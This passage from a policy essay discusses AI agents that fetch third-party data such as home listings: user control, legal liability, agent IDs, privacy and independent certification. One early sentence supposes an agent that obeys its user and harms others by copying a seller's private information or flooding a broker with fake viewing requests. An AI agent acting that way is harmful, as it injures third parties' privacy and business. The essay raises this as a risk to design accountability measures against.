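But if users won't pay enough for the agent, its maker may return to advertising or commissions. User control also doesn't give the agent any right to other people's listings. And an agent that obeys its user may harm others, for example by copying a seller's private information or flooding a broker with fake viewing requests.

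Control can also shift legal responsibility to the user. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity partly because it treated the shopping agent as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon. If courts extended that reasoning to losses, users could be responsible for mistakes in software they could not practically inspect. A law that protects user-controlled agents would therefore need to keep developers responsible for defects, even when users choose the agent's goals.

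### Agent IDs and independent certification

The data holder does not have to run identity checks itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for particular instances of an AI system, such as one chat session. Other parties could use the ID to look up information such as any safety certifications and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person or company, certify its properties, report incidents and reverse harmful actions.

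In the sold-home example, the agent could present a digitally signed ID when it asks for the listing. The listing service would check that the ID is genuine and that an approved body has certified the agent. It would then log the ID and its answer, "sold". If the buyer later complained, an investigator could trace the ID to the company that ran the agent and compare that company's records with the listing service's log.

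The ID does not have to reveal the buyer's name to the listing service. A separate body could record whose ID it is and disclose the name only for a valid complaint. Otherwise, data holders could use the IDs to follow a person's home search, loan applications and legal questions across databases.

Certification would have to test the whole product, because an accurate model can still give wrong answers if its connector sends outdated data. A certifier could give an agent 1,000 listings whose status had changed within the past hour and count the mistakes. The certifier would need to repeat the test after major updates. Small developers might struggle to pay for these tests, and a certifier that depends on developers' fees may be too lenient. Public funding, random assignment of certifiers and published error rates would reduce these problems.

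With these safeguards, independent certification could replace many of the identity and security checks that each data holder now runs. One approval could work at hundreds of listing services, and a holder that rejected a certified agent would find it harder to cite security as the reason. The holder could still refuse for commercial reasons unless the law required it to admit certified agents, as Zhang and Xu propose for agents that work inside customers' accounts. For pooled listings, such a law would also have to settle the price. Holders would still need the power to block a certified agent in an emergency, with a quick outside review to keep a temporary block from becoming permanent.
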